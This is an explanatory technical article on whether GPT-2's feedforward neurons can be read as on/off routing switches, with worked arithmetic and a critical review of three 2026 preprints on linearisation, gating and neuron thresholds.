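# Reading feedforward neurons in transformers as on/off routing: how it is done and how to test it

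## What a feedforward neuron does, and in what sense it is a switch

A transformer is the type of neural network behind current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a much-studied example. It has about 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and twelve blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and a feedforward layer, or MLP, which processes each position separately. The intermediate units of a feedforward layer are its neurons, and GPT-2 Small has 3,072 of them per layer.

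One proposed way to interpret these neurons is as switches. A researcher sorts tokens into groups, finds the few neurons whose firing differs most between the groups, records each neuron as on or off, and interprets the resulting string of bits as a rule that sends tokens through different computations. The layer's arithmetic limits what such a rule can mean.

### The arithmetic of one layer

Each token position carries a vector, 768 numbers long in GPT-2 Small. It starts as a learned vector for the token plus one for its position, and every layer adds its output to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. If h is the residual stream at the start of a block, and LN is layer normalisation (a step that brings each vector to a standard scale), the block computes

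h′ = h + Attention(LN(h))

h″ = h′ + FF(LN(h′))

Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, prints a one-line version that leaves the attention output out of the outer sum, which looks like a slip. The feedforward layer itself, with x for its normalised input, is

FF(x) = W_out · GELU(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

W_in is a 3,072 × 768 matrix that expands the vector, GELU applies a nonlinear function to each of the 3,072 numbers, and W_out reduces the result back to 768 numbers. The fourfold expansion is the usual choice (*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). Balogh counts 8d² + 5d parameters per feedforward layer, where d is the model width, which gives about 4.7 million for each layer in GPT-2 Small.

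A neuron is one coordinate of the intermediate vector, the definition that *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses. Neuron i has an input vector w_i (a row of W_in), a bias b_i and an output vector u_i (a column of W_out). Its pre-activation is z_i = w_i · x + b_i, its activation is a_i = GELU(z_i), and the layer is a weighted sum:

FF(x) = b_out + a_1 u_1 + a_2 u_2 + … + a_3072 u_3072

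A neuron measures how far x lines up with one direction and adds a multiple of another direction to the residual stream. All 3,072 neurons in the layer do this in parallel from the same x. None receives input from another neuron in that layer, so a routing account cannot have one neuron switch another on or off within the layer.

Without GELU, the layer's width would add little. Balogh shows that the two matrices would multiply into one, W_out W_in, making the layer a single affine map (a linear map plus a constant). That product is a 768 × 768 matrix, with an eighth as many entries as the original two combined.

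The blog post *mlp facts* gives a simple example of what a nonlinearity adds, using ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and sets negative ones to zero. Suppose that "Michael" and "Jordan" each add 1 to a neuron's pre-activation, and that its bias is −1. The neuron outputs 1 for "Michael Jordan" and 0 for "Alexis Jordan", so it activates only for the full name, like a logical AND. A purely linear unit would also pass along partial matches.

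### GELU at a few inputs

GELU multiplies its input by a fraction: GELU(z) = z · Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Arithmetic from that definition gives:

| Pre-activation z | Fraction passed, Φ(z) | GELU(z) | ReLU(z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.001 | −0.004 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.159 | −0.159 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.309 | −0.154 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.691 | 0.346 | 0.5 |
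| 1 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 2.996 | 3 |

GPT-2 uses a tanh-based approximation of GELU, as Modular's coding tutorial *Feed-forward network (MLP)* notes. At these inputs, the approximation matches exact GELU to three decimals.

Balogh describes GELU as roughly the identity above 1 and roughly zero below −3. The upper limit is loose, since at 1 the output is still 16% below the input. Between these limits, a neuron is neither fully on nor fully off, and its activation can be slightly negative, reaching a minimum of about −0.17 near an input of −0.75.

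### When the on/off description is exact

For ReLU the switch picture is an identity. ReLU(z) is z times 1 when z is positive and z times 0 otherwise. Put those ones and zeros, for a given input x, on the diagonal of a matrix D(x), and

W_out · ReLU(W_in x + b_in) = W_out · D(x) · (W_in x + b_in)

with b_out added to both sides to complete the layer. As long as D(x) stays the same, the layer is an affine map whose matrix is W_out D W_in. That matrix is the sum of the products u_i w_iᵀ over the neurons that are on, so switching a neuron on adds one such product to the map.

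A made-up layer has two inputs, two outputs, two neurons and no biases. Neuron A has pre-activation x₁ − x₂ and output vector (1, 1). Neuron B has pre-activation x₁ + x₂ and output vector (1, −1).

With both neurons on (pattern 11), the output is (x₁ − x₂)(1, 1) + (x₁ + x₂)(1, −1), or (2x₁, −2x₂). With A off and B on (pattern 01), it is (x₁ + x₂, −x₁ − x₂). The first linear map keeps the two inputs separate, while the second keeps only their sum. The input (3, 1) has pre-activations 2 and 4, so its pattern is 11 and its output is (6, −2). The input (1, 3) has pre-activations −2 and 4, so its pattern is 01 and its output is (4, −4). The map for pattern 11 would have given (2, −6) for that input.

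If GELU replaces ReLU, the input (1, 3) gives about (3.95, −4.05), and the pattern still predicts the output well. But the input (1, 1.5) puts neuron A at −0.5, inside the band. ReLU gives (2.5, −2.5) there and GELU gives about (2.33, −2.64), because neuron A still contributes under GELU even though the pattern records it as off.

An exact identity holds for GELU if the diagonal of D(x) can contain the fractions Φ(z_i) instead of only zeros and ones. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* uses the same property in SiLU, a close relative of GELU that multiplies z by a sigmoid, an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. With the sigmoid factors frozen at their values for one input sequence, several open-weight models become linear maps that reproduce the predicted output embedding almost exactly. This works for any values of the factors, including fractions, so its success is not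 evidence that a network's gates are binary.

Rounding the fractions to 0 or 1 replaces GELU with ReLU, which raises a single neuron's activation by at most about 0.17 and never lowers it (arithmetic). The layer adds up 3,072 of these small differences, each multiplied by its own output vector, and nothing in the formula guarantees that they cancel. Balogh uses averaging over thousands of units to explain why a linear map imitates many feedforward layers so well, not to show that these differences cancel. That explanation is hard to reconcile with a strong claim that neurons act as switches. If a layer is nearly linear for most tokens, then most changes in D(x) make little difference to its output, and switching can matter much only for an unusual minority of tokens.

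### Layers with a separate gate

Many later language models use gated feedforward layers, which Noam Shazeer proposed in 2020 under names such as GeGLU and SwiGLU. Leaving out biases, GeGLU computes

FF(x) = W_out · (GELU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SwiGLU has SiLU in place of GELU. Each hidden unit now has two input vectors, one for the gate and one for the signal that the gate scales.

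The explicit gate makes the on/off reading cleaner in one respect, because a gate near zero silences the unit whatever the signal. But knowing that the gate is open reveals less about the unit's effect than knowing that a GPT-2 neuron is on. The signal can be positive or negative, so an open unit may add or subtract some multiple of its output vector, and a single on/off bit does not include the sign. The zero-one identity also fails. Even with a ReLU gate, an open unit would contribute the product of two linear functions of x, which is quadratic, so the layer would no longer be an affine map for a fixed bit pattern.

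Balogh also cites work by Dooms and colleagues (2025) on bilinear layers, which keep the product but drop the nonlinear function from the gate. These layers have no flat region in which a unit is off, and by his account they still model language competitively. So a feedforward layer can work without anything like a switch, though this doesn't show what GPT-2 learned to do with the switches it has.

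### Two older descriptions of the same layer

*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) traces the idea that a feedforward layer works like a memory to the original transformer paper of 2017. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea on a trained model. It calls w_i a key, u_i a value, and the activation a coefficient, which sets how much of the value the layer adds. The layer closely resembles a standard neural memory, differing mainly in that it does not normalise its coefficients to sum to 1.

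"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" studied a 16-layer model with 4,096 ReLU neurons per layer, sampling ten neurons from each layer. For each of these 160 neurons, it retrieved the 25 text prefixes from the training data that activated the neuron most, and graduate students looked for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, and the patterns covered 65–80% of the prefixes. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly shallow, such as a shared last word, while those from layer 10 up were more often topics.

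The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues turned each output vector into a ranking of next tokens and checked whether the top token matched the one that followed the prefix that activated the neuron most strongly. The two almost never matched in the lower ten layers. Above those layers, the match rate rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but still a small share of neurons.

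For on/off routing, their measurements of whole layers matter more. A typical input gave a nonzero activation to between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons, or roughly 400 to 2,000. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every neuron in it. The output combines hundreds of terms, so a rule that names eight neurons leaves out nearly all of them. The method also labels each neuron from the 25 examples that activate it most strongly. That label may not fit the neuron's weaker activations, which an on/off reading counts the same as strong ones.

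The other description comes from approximation theory. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *A Spline Theory of Deep Learning*, showed that a network built from ReLU-like functions is a continuous piecewise-affine function. It divides the input space into regions with flat sides and applies one affine map in each. For a single ReLU layer, this is the geometric form of the D(x) identity. Each neuron has one boundary, where its pre-activation is zero, and a region is the set of inputs that share a bit pattern. The Max Planck Society's *AI benefits from measured non-linearity* (2026) gives a similar description of other architectures, describing the nonlinear units in sequence models with limited nonlinearity as switches between linear processing modes.

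### What a routing claim has to add

The claim that "the neurons act as switches" is therefore nearly trivial, because any ReLU layer switches by construction, even an untrained one with random weights. The full bit pattern doesn't help either. Boundaries from 3,072 neurons can divide a 768-dimensional space into as many as roughly 10^748 regions (arithmetic), so nearly every token in a million-token corpus could have its own pattern. A list of these patterns would then do little more than identify individual tokens.

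A routing claim worth testing therefore has to be about a small set of neurons. Eight neurons have 256 possible patterns, few enough for a person to tabulate. Someone reading the table should also be able to say what the tokens under a pattern have in common, and that description should hold on text not used to find it. Balogh reports a failure to generalize in GPT-2 Medium. He trained a classifier to pick out the tokens for which a linear map could replace the layer, and it seemed to separate function words ("the", "of") from content words. But lists of tokens that needed the nonlinearity in one text sample predicted almost nothing about which tokens needed it in another.

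The on/off patterns must also have more structure than the firing rates alone would produce. Two neurons that fire independently, each on 90% of tokens, will be in the same state on 82% of tokens (0.9² + 0.1²), so agreement between usually-on neurons proves little by itself. For "routing" to have its ordinary meaning, the patterns must also have a causal effect.

That last requirement separates two claims that writers on the subject often conflate. Descriptive routing means that the bit pattern, which records which of the chosen neurons are on, predicts how the layer processes a token, for instance whether it will do something far from linear. Causal routing means that changing the pattern changes the processing in the way the rule specifies. A pattern can predict the processing without controlling it, just as a fuel gauge predicts when a car will stop but bending the needle doesn't keep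 the car running.

The architecture makes it hard to justify the claim that a handful of neurons causally route tokens. Switching neuron i off only removes the term a_i u_i from the layer's output. It cannot redirect a token to other neurons in that layer, because neurons in one layer do not feed each other. Any effect on other neurons has to pass through later layers, and GPT-2 Small's last block is followed only by a final normalisation and the conversion to next-token probabilities. So if a neuron in that block appears to gate the others in its layer, it and the others must be responding to the same features of x.

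The usual causal test is ablation, which removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to a reference value, such as its average, to see what changes. The choice of value matters for neurons that are nearly always on, because setting them to zero puts the network in a state that rarely occurs. The choice of what to ablate matters more. Deleting a whole layer's output at the tokens that show a certain pattern tests whether the layer is important at those tokens. Because this leaves the pattern itself unchanged, the result supports descriptive routing but doesn't show whether the pattern controls anything.

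Researchers mostly report the damage from an ablation as a change in perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. The loss on each token in the text is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. An average loss of 3 is a perplexity of about 20, equivalent to guessing among 20 equally likely tokens. A 10% rise in perplexity always means the average loss rose by about 0.095, which is ln 1.1.

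### The three preprints

Peter Balogh's three 2026 preprints are the fullest attempt to read GPT-2's feedforward neurons as routing. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (March) measures how much worse a model gets when a linear map replaces a feedforward layer. It tests GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large and four Pythia models. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (March) turns to GPT-2 Small and makes the routing claim itself, centred on a few neurons in the last layer. *Darkness Visible* (April) extends the account to 27 named neurons in that layer.

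The routing papers use an analogy with Claude Shannon's 1938 work, which showed that engineers could analyse relay circuits as on/off logic and ignore how much current flowed. Balogh presents the analogy as a perspective, not a formal equivalence, and grants that magnitudes matter in a feedforward layer. A neuron may count as on at both activation 0.2 and activation 4, but it adds twenty times as much of its output vector at 4.

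Balogh is the sole author of all three preprints, and preprints are posted without journal or conference review. He released code and data with the last one, but as of October 2026 no independent group appears to have repeated the measurements. Some of the numbers also conflict. The most important single neuron, N2123, fires on about 10% of tokens in one table and about 71% in another.

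## Sorting tokens by how much they need the nonlinearity

Finding neurons whose firing differs between groups of tokens requires first sorting the tokens into groups. The routing preprint on GPT-2 Small sorts them by how badly a linear map approximates the layer at each token. In his study of six other models, Balogh sorts them by how much the linear map worsens next-token prediction. The two measures can rank the same tokens differently, and the models also differ, so the two sets of results can't be compared token by token.

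### The nonlinear residual

Let x_t be the layer's normalised input at token t, and y_t its output. Least squares finds the matrix A and constant c that make the squared errors of the prediction A x_t + c, summed over all tokens in a sample, as small as possible. The nonlinear residual is the remaining error at each token,

r_t = y_t − (A x_t + c)

and its length, ‖r_t‖, is the score used for sorting. A is not the product W_out W_in that results from deleting GELU. It is the best linear imitation of the layer with GELU in place, so it already includes the average effect of the nonlinearity.

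The procedure then cuts the tokens into three groups by percentile of ‖r_t‖: the bottom 25% ("linear-default"), the 50th to 70th percentile ("barely nonlinear") and the top 5%. In a sample of 500,000 tokens, these groups contain 125,000, 100,000 and 25,000, so half of the sample belongs to no group. The gaps make the groups easier to tell apart, but a rule found this way is fitted to only half of the tokens. The middle label is also misleading, since a "barely nonlinear" token has a larger residual than at least half of all tokens. Percentile cuts also produce a top 5% in any layer, even one so close to linear that the ranking is mostly noise.

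Average residuals in GPT-2 Small range from 8.2 in layer 1 to 44.1 in layer 11, the last of the twelve layers numbered from 0. That doesn't make layer 11 five times as nonlinear, because a layer that writes larger vectors will tend to leave larger errors. The same problem affects the ranking of tokens within a layer, as two made-up tokens show:

| Token | Layer output | Linear prediction | Residual norm | Relative residual |
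|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | (0, 0) | 5 | 1.0 |
| B | (60, 80) | (54, 72) | 10 | 0.1 |

The linear map predicts 90% of the layer's output for token B and none of it for token A. Sorting by residual norm still ranks A as more linear than B, but only because the layer's output for A is small.

The relative residual, ‖r_t‖ / ‖y_t‖, reverses the order. This matters in practice for GPT-2 Small. The routing preprint groups tokens by how many of seven usually-on neurons fire in layer 11, and the average output norm ranges from 70 when all seven fire to 194 when none does. The average over all tokens is about 86, so the average residual is about half the size of the average output (calculated from the published tables). Grouping tokens by residual norm could therefore largely group them by output size. A simple check is to sort tokens into bands of similar output norm and see whether the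 neurons that separate the residual-norm groups still do so within each band.

The relative residual has its own weakness, since it grows without limit as the output approaches zero. Suppose a layer has one ReLU neuron, and 95 of 100 tokens give it pre-activations spread evenly over 1, 2 and 3, while the other five give −2. The best linear fit works out to about 0.73z + 0.59. Its error is 0.86 on the five tokens where the neuron outputs zero and at most 0.32 on the rest, so those five make up the whole top 5%. Their residuals are large because the common tokens determined most of the fit. A token can therefore have a large residual because it is unusual, even if the layer computes nothing elaborate there.

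For that reason it helps to list the tokens in each group before interpreting any neurons. Existing descriptions of GPT-2 Small disagree about the tokens at which none of the seven neurons fires. These tokens have the largest outputs, and so probably many of the large residuals. The routing preprint describes them as function words such as "a", "the" and "to", which make up 2.3% of its sample. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) counts 206 of them out of 204,800 tokens, or 0.1%, and describes 27% of those 206 as paragraph breaks and rare subwords. These can hardly be the same set of tokens. If paragraph breaks make up much of a high-residual group, a neuron that separates this group from the rest may only detect paragraph breaks.

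### Measuring the cost in next-token loss

Neither version of the residual shows whether the error matters to the model. An error of length 10 may point in a direction that barely changes the prediction, while a shorter one may push down the correct token. Linearisation loss measures the consequence directly:

linearisation loss at t = (loss with the linear map) − (loss with the original layer)

If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.50 with the original layer and 0.40 with the linear map, the linearisation loss is ln(0.50/0.40), or 0.22. If the probability rises from 0.20 to 0.22, the loss is −0.10, which means the linear map improved the prediction. A residual norm is never negative, so it can't identify the tokens whose predictions the nonlinearity makes worse. One preprint uses "delta" for the residual, and the other uses it for the loss difference.

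Balogh fitted each linear map on 10,000 tokens from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with a small penalty on large weights. He then replaced one feedforward layer at a time with its linear map at every position and measured the change in perplexity on other text. He also trained gates that switch between the linear map and the original layer at each position.

| Model | Cheapest layer to replace | Costliest layer to replace | Best layer with a gate | Average share sent to the linear map |
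|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | layer 8, +1.6% | layer 23, +12.3% | layer 9, −0.10% | 39.9% |
| GPT-2 Large | layer 5, +0.38% | layer 31, +3.7% | layer 5, −0.25% | 40.9% |
| Pythia-160M | layer 5, +8.6% | layer 2, +117.9% | layer 0, +1.57% | 42.4% |
| Pythia-410M | layer 12, +3.1% | layer 6, +28.6% | layer 12, +1.25% | 43.5% |
| Pythia-1B | layer 6, +7.4% | layer 2, +31.7% | layer 0, +0.13% | 26.9% |
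| Pythia-2.8B | layer 10, +1.9% | layer 0, +513.2% | layer 3, −0.13% | 37.1% |

The percentages in the middle three columns are changes in perplexity. The three smaller Pythia models have only five or six tested layers each, so the change may be smaller or larger in an untested layer than in any of the tested ones.

Replacement does little harm in most of GPT-2. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing any one of layers 2 to 15 degrades the model by 1.6% to 2.5%, and replacing the last layer degrades it far more. This fits the routing work's focus on the last layer, although the two studies used different models. Replacement does more harm in Pythia. Balogh writes that every model has middle layers that can be replaced with less than 4% degradation, but the lowest figures in his table for the tested layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B are 8.6% and 7.4%. In Pythia-2.8B, replacing layer 0 ruins the model,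 while replacing any one of layers 7 to 15 degrades it by less than 4%.

Balogh suggests that the order of operations is the likely cause of the difference. Unlike GPT-2, Pythia runs attention and the feedforward layer in parallel from the same input, so the feedforward layer doesn't receive the current block's attention output. This is plausible, but the two model families also encode position differently and were trained on different data, and no experiment here changes one of these factors while holding the others fixed. The contrast does show that a result about how much nonlinearity GPT-2 uses can't be assumed to hold for transformers in general.

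### How a weak gate can still save much

The simplest gate is a logistic regression on the layer's input:

g(x) = sigmoid(w · x + b)

The model uses the linear map when g(x) exceeds 0.5 and the original layer otherwise. In GPT-2 Medium, the gate has 1,025 parameters, one per input dimension plus b. Larger gates with several hidden units gave no consistent benefit.

To train the gates, Balogh computed linearisation losses for 25,000 to 50,000 positions and labelled those at or below the median "linear OK". If the linear map was strictly better at fewer than 5% of positions, he lowered the threshold to the 25th percentile. He scored the gates by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "linear OK" position gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one from the other class. The gates reached only 0.54 to 0.61, where guessing gives 0.5. Yet they sent 25% to 56% of positions in GPT-2 to the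 linear map while raising perplexity by less than 1%.

These results are compatible because the losses are heavily skewed, so most of the gate's mistakes barely increase the loss. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median linearisation loss is 0.003. At the 95th percentile it is 0.45, meaning the linear map cuts the probability of the correct token by about 36% (1 − e^−0.45).

In a hypothetical set of 100 tokens, replacing the layer with a linear map leaves the loss unchanged on 90 and raises it by 0.3 on each of the other 10. Replacing the layer for all 100 raises the average loss by 0.03, or perplexity by about 3%. Sending 40 random tokens to the linear map would include four affected tokens on average and raise perplexity by about 1.2%. A gate that sends 38 unaffected tokens and two affected ones raises perplexity by about 0.6%, half the increase from random selection, even though its AUC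 for separating the two kinds is only 0.61.

The published AUC may also understate how well the gate works because it splits tokens at the median loss. Tokens just above and just below the median have almost the same loss, so ranking them is hard and pointless. An AUC for picking out the worst 5% of losses would better measure how well the gate finds the tokens that matter.

The same cutoff weakens the claim about how much of GPT-2's nonlinearity is unnecessary. A gate trained on labels that mark half of all positions as linear will tend to send a large share of positions to the linear map, whatever the layer. Pythia-410M has an average share of 43.5%, higher than either GPT-2 model, although replacing its layers raises perplexity more. The share therefore depends partly on how the labels were made, and only the perplexity increase at a given share measures how dispensable the nonlinearity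 is.

Even that perplexity increase needs a comparison with random routing, for which Balogh reports no perplexity. If the loss increases at different positions add up, sending a random 40% of positions to the linear map gives 0.4 times the average loss increase from linearising every position. By this arithmetic, random routing would raise perplexity by less than 1% in any layer where full replacement raises it by 2.5% or less, which includes layers 2 to 15 of GPT-2 Medium. In these layers, an increase under 1% shows that the layer is easy to approximate with a linear map, but it is little evidence that the gate chooses positions well.

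In the best cases, the gates seem to choose positions better than random routing would. At layer 9 of GPT-2 Medium, a gate that sent 35% of positions to the linear map lowered perplexity by 0.10%, whereas random routing should have raised it by 0.6% to 0.9%, by our calculation. Balogh found a slight improvement over the original model in 4 of 23 layers of GPT-2 Medium and 11 of 36 in GPT-2 Large, and interprets this as overfitting by the original layers. But these counts use the best of several gates for each layer, and the evaluation text had 12,000 tokens, so gains of 0.1% could come from that selection.

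He also switched on the best gate in every tested layer of GPT-2 Medium at once, and estimated that this would cut the arithmetic in a forward pass by about 21%. The summary of that experiment doesn't include a perplexity for the combined model. If each of 23 layers raised perplexity by 0.5%, the increases would compound to about 12%.

In a further experiment, Balogh replaced layers 10 to 13 of GPT-2 Medium with frozen linear maps, which raised perplexity on WikiText-103 by 17.9%. After fine-tuning on 117.9 million tokens, perplexity was 10.2% below that of the original model, and he concludes that the nonlinearity in those layers was "actively harmful". But in his control, fine-tuning the ordinary model with all its nonlinear layers intact lowered perplexity by 14.8%, compared with 13.5% for the linear version after longer training. Only a version with learned gates did better than the control,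 lowering perplexity by 17.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore more than made up for any harm from the nonlinear layers, though a mixture of linear and nonlinear paths may still be the better design.

### Whether the need comes from the token or its context

A routing rule would be simplest if certain words always needed the nonlinearity. The failure of token lists to carry over to new text already counts against that. Balogh tested it in another way by splitting the layer's input into the token's embedding, e, and everything else, x − e, which he calls the contextual contribution. He trained separate gates on 50,000 tokens:

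| GPT-2 Medium | Full input | Embedding only | Context only | "Token type" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.536 | 0.533 | 0.538 | 0.545 |
| Layer 12 | 0.579 | 0.568 | 0.575 | 0.579 |
| Layer 23 | 0.609 | 0.567 | 0.605 | 0.607 |

The entries are AUCs. Balogh concludes that context carries virtually all of the signal and that token identity adds essentially nothing. The first claim is reasonable in a narrow sense, because the context gate comes within 0.004 of the full gate at every layer. The second is too strong, because the embedding alone provides most of the little signal there is in layers 1 and 12. The predictor in the last column, which he does not define in his description of the method, also scores higher than the context gate at all three layers. If that predictor represents the token's category, then knowing the category is as useful as knowing the context.

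Subtracting e also doesn't remove the token from the "context" part. Earlier layers have already processed the token and written the results into x, and these remain after the subtraction. The subtraction can also add the token back with its sign reversed. If x had no overlap with e, x − e would point partly away from e. Balogh reports a cosine of about −0.35 between the two parts and takes it as a sign that context overwrites the token. But with his norms for layer 23 (3.1 for the embedding and 9.7 for the rest), subtraction alone would give −3.1/9.7, or about −0.32.

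A cleaner experiment would keep the token fixed and vary the text around it. Every occurrence of a token such as "the" has the same embedding apart from the position term, so a gate that still predicts linearisation loss must be using something other than the token's identity. Two other results do support the view that no simple sorting exists. Thirteen features, including word frequency and part of speech, explained at most 1.3% of the variance in linearisation loss at the three layers tested. Balogh also grouped inputs into 20 clusters by similarity, and at the same three layers every cluster contained both tokens that needed the nonlinearity and tokens that didn't.

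### What a failed polynomial fit can show

The routing preprint also argues that the computation is discrete by testing whether polynomials can predict the nonlinear residual. The argument is that a polynomial should predict the residual if it is a smooth function of the input. The test compresses the input to its leading principal components, the directions along which inputs vary most, and fits polynomials of degree 2 to 7 by ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. R² is the share of the residual's variance that the fit explains on tokens held out from training.

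The best R² was 0.06 in layer 9 and 0.26 in layer 11. A smooth function can also look rough when two groups of tokens follow different curves, so the preprint includes fits within clusters from five clustering methods. None revealed separate smooth branches, except for paragraph breaks, which had an R² of 0.45.

These fits could have failed because of too little training data rather than discreteness. A full cubic in 50 input dimensions has 23,426 terms, and there were only about 7,000 training tokens. With more than three coefficients per token, the result depends heavily on the ridge penalty, and a poor score on held-out tokens is unsurprising even if the true function is a cubic.

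Leaving out cross-terms, such as x₁x₂, solves that problem by leaving only 150 terms, but it creates a worse one because a sum of separate curves can't express how two inputs combine. For example, it can't reproduce (x₁ + x₂)², which contains 2x₁x₂. Since every neuron takes a weighted sum of all inputs before applying GELU, most of the nonlinearity should be in the cross-terms. The range of degrees suggests that the fits did omit them, because a full polynomial of degree 7 in 50 dimensions has about 264 million terms. Anyone repeating the test should check which terms the code builds.

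In a sensitivity check on layer 9, R² for cubics stayed between 0.028 and 0.043 as the number of components varied from 10 to 100. A full cubic in 10 components has only 286 terms, so an excess of terms can't explain the low R² there. But 10 components out of 768 may leave out most of what the neurons respond to.

Even a flawless fit would not support the inference, because the layer is known to be smooth. GELU has no jumps or corners, and neither does a weighted sum of 3,072 GELUs. A low R² can only mean that the function is too complicated for that family of polynomials on those inputs. Nor would a high R² show that a function is smooth, because a polynomial can also fit a hard switch well. The hardest switch available is a single ReLU neuron. If its pre-activations z are normally distributed, the best linear fit leaves a residual of |z|/2 minus a constant, and a quadratic in z explains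 88% of that residual's variance (arithmetic).

The preprint's exceptions raise the same problem. It explains the good polynomial fit for paragraph breaks as a switching pattern with one condition and one outcome, which implies that a polynomial can fit a switch. Layer 11, which has the clearest routing structure, is also the layer where polynomials did better.

A positive control would show whether the test can detect a quadratic function. Replacing GELU with z² in a copy of the layer makes the copy's output exactly quadratic in x. If the same pipeline also scores near 0.05 on that copy, we can't infer anything about the real layer's form from its low scores.

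The discrete account can also be tested directly. If a few neurons capture most of the switching in a GELU layer, then fitting a separate linear map for each of their on/off patterns should leave a much smaller residual on held-out tokens than fitting a single map, or fitting separate maps to random groups of the same sizes. Clusters of tokens support this account only if the layer's computation is simpler within each cluster than across all tokens, as it would be if the layer were switching between linear maps.

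## Deciding when a neuron counts as on

Fitting a separate linear map for each on/off pattern requires a rule for when a neuron counts as on. A GELU neuron has no built-in point at which it turns on, so the researcher has to choose one. The choice greatly affects the measured firing rate of N2123, a neuron in GPT-2 Small's last layer that tends to fire when seven usually-on neurons, the consensus neurons, do not. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) counts a neuron as on when its activation is above 0.1, and N2123 fires on 11.3% of tokens. In *Darkness Visible*, a month later, Balogh applies the same threshold to the absolute value of the activation, and N2123 fires on 70.9%.

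### Four possible rules

The table shows the arithmetic for four rules applied to a few pre-activations. The cut at 1.0 comes from Balogh, who places it between two peaks in N2123's distribution.

| Pre-activation | GELU | GELU above 0.1 | Absolute GELU above 0.1 | Pre-activation above 0 | GELU above 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.046 | off | off | off | off |
| −1 | −0.159 | off | on | off | off |
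| −0.1 | −0.046 | off | off | off | off |
| 0.1 | 0.054 | off | off | on | off |
| 0.5 | 0.346 | on | on | on | off |
| 2 | 1.954 | on | on | on | on |

A positive threshold on the activation is equivalent to a threshold on the pre-activation, because GELU rises steadily once its input is positive. For example, an activation above 0.1 means a pre-activation above about 0.18. This rule counts every negative activation as off, even those near −0.17, which contribute more to the layer's output than an activation of 0.1 does.

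Counting a neuron as on when its pre-activation is positive avoids having to choose a threshold. A ReLU neuron would also switch at zero, so this rule gives the same pattern as the ReLU identity. But it counts a neuron as on at 0.01 and off at −0.01, even though the neuron adds almost nothing to the output in either case.

Thresholding the absolute value tests whether the neuron contributes a noticeable amount in either direction. That could suit a study of which neurons affect the output at all, but a single bit then covers contributions with opposite signs. With GELU, the neuron also turns on, off and on again as the pre-activation z rises, unlike an ordinary switch. The equation z · Φ(z) = −0.1 has two solutions, at about −1.5 and −0.25, and between them the activation is more negative than −0.1. So the neuron is off below −1.5, on from −1.5 to −0.25, off again up to 0.18, and on above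 that.

GELU never falls below about −0.17, so any threshold above 0.17 gives the same bits whether it is applied to the activation or to its absolute value. This will be useful for comparing the preprints.

Few activations lie near a cut placed between two peaks, so moving the cut slightly changes few bits. But the histogram has to be of pre-activations, because GELU can create a second peak by itself. It maps all pre-activations from −1.5 to −0.25 to a range of activations only 0.07 wide. For example, normally distributed pre-activations with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1 have one peak, but the resulting activations have two, one just below 1.5 and a narrow one at −0.17 (arithmetic). Two peaks in the activations are therefore weak evidence that the neuron has learned to behave like a switch.

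### How much the threshold changes

Balogh repeated the March analysis at five thresholds. A token's consensus level is the number of consensus neurons that fire on it, from 0 to 7. The last column gives the difference between N2123's firing rates at levels 0 and 7, in percentage points. The values in the second column are calculated.

| GELU threshold | Equivalent pre-activation | N2123 firing rate | Average rate of the seven | Average exclusivity | Range across levels |
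|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 13.1% | 79.2% | 94.1% | 96.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.09 | 12.2% | 77.2% | 95.0% | 95.9 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 11.3% | 74.5% | 95.8% | 94.3 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 7.9% | 50.9% | 98.5% | 66.3 |
| 1.00 | 1.14 | 6.2% | 23.4% | 99.3% | 23.0 |

Exclusivity is the share of tokens on which only one of the two neurons fires, among tokens on which at least one does. At all five thresholds, N2123's firing rate falls steadily as the consensus level rises, and Balogh concludes that the choice of 0.1 is not critical. That is right for thresholds up to 0.1, where the results barely change. Counting a neuron as on whenever its pre-activation is positive would presumably give much the same result, since a threshold of 0.01 is already close to that.

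At a threshold of 1.0, however, the consensus neurons fire on only 23.4% of tokens on average, so level 0 becomes common instead of rare. N2123 fires on at least 23% of the tokens at level 0 and on 6.2% of all tokens, so level 0 could now hold as many as 27% of all tokens (6.2% / 23%), compared with 2.3% at a threshold of 0.1. Many of these will be ordinary tokens on which N2123 is quiet. The range therefore shrinks mostly because level 0 has a different meaning, so the smaller range doesn't show that N2123 has become less selective.

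The rise in exclusivity is also at least partly due to lower firing rates, since two neurons that fire less often will overlap less even if they are unrelated. Independent neurons with the average rates in the table would have an exclusivity of about 87% at the lowest threshold and 95% at the highest (arithmetic).

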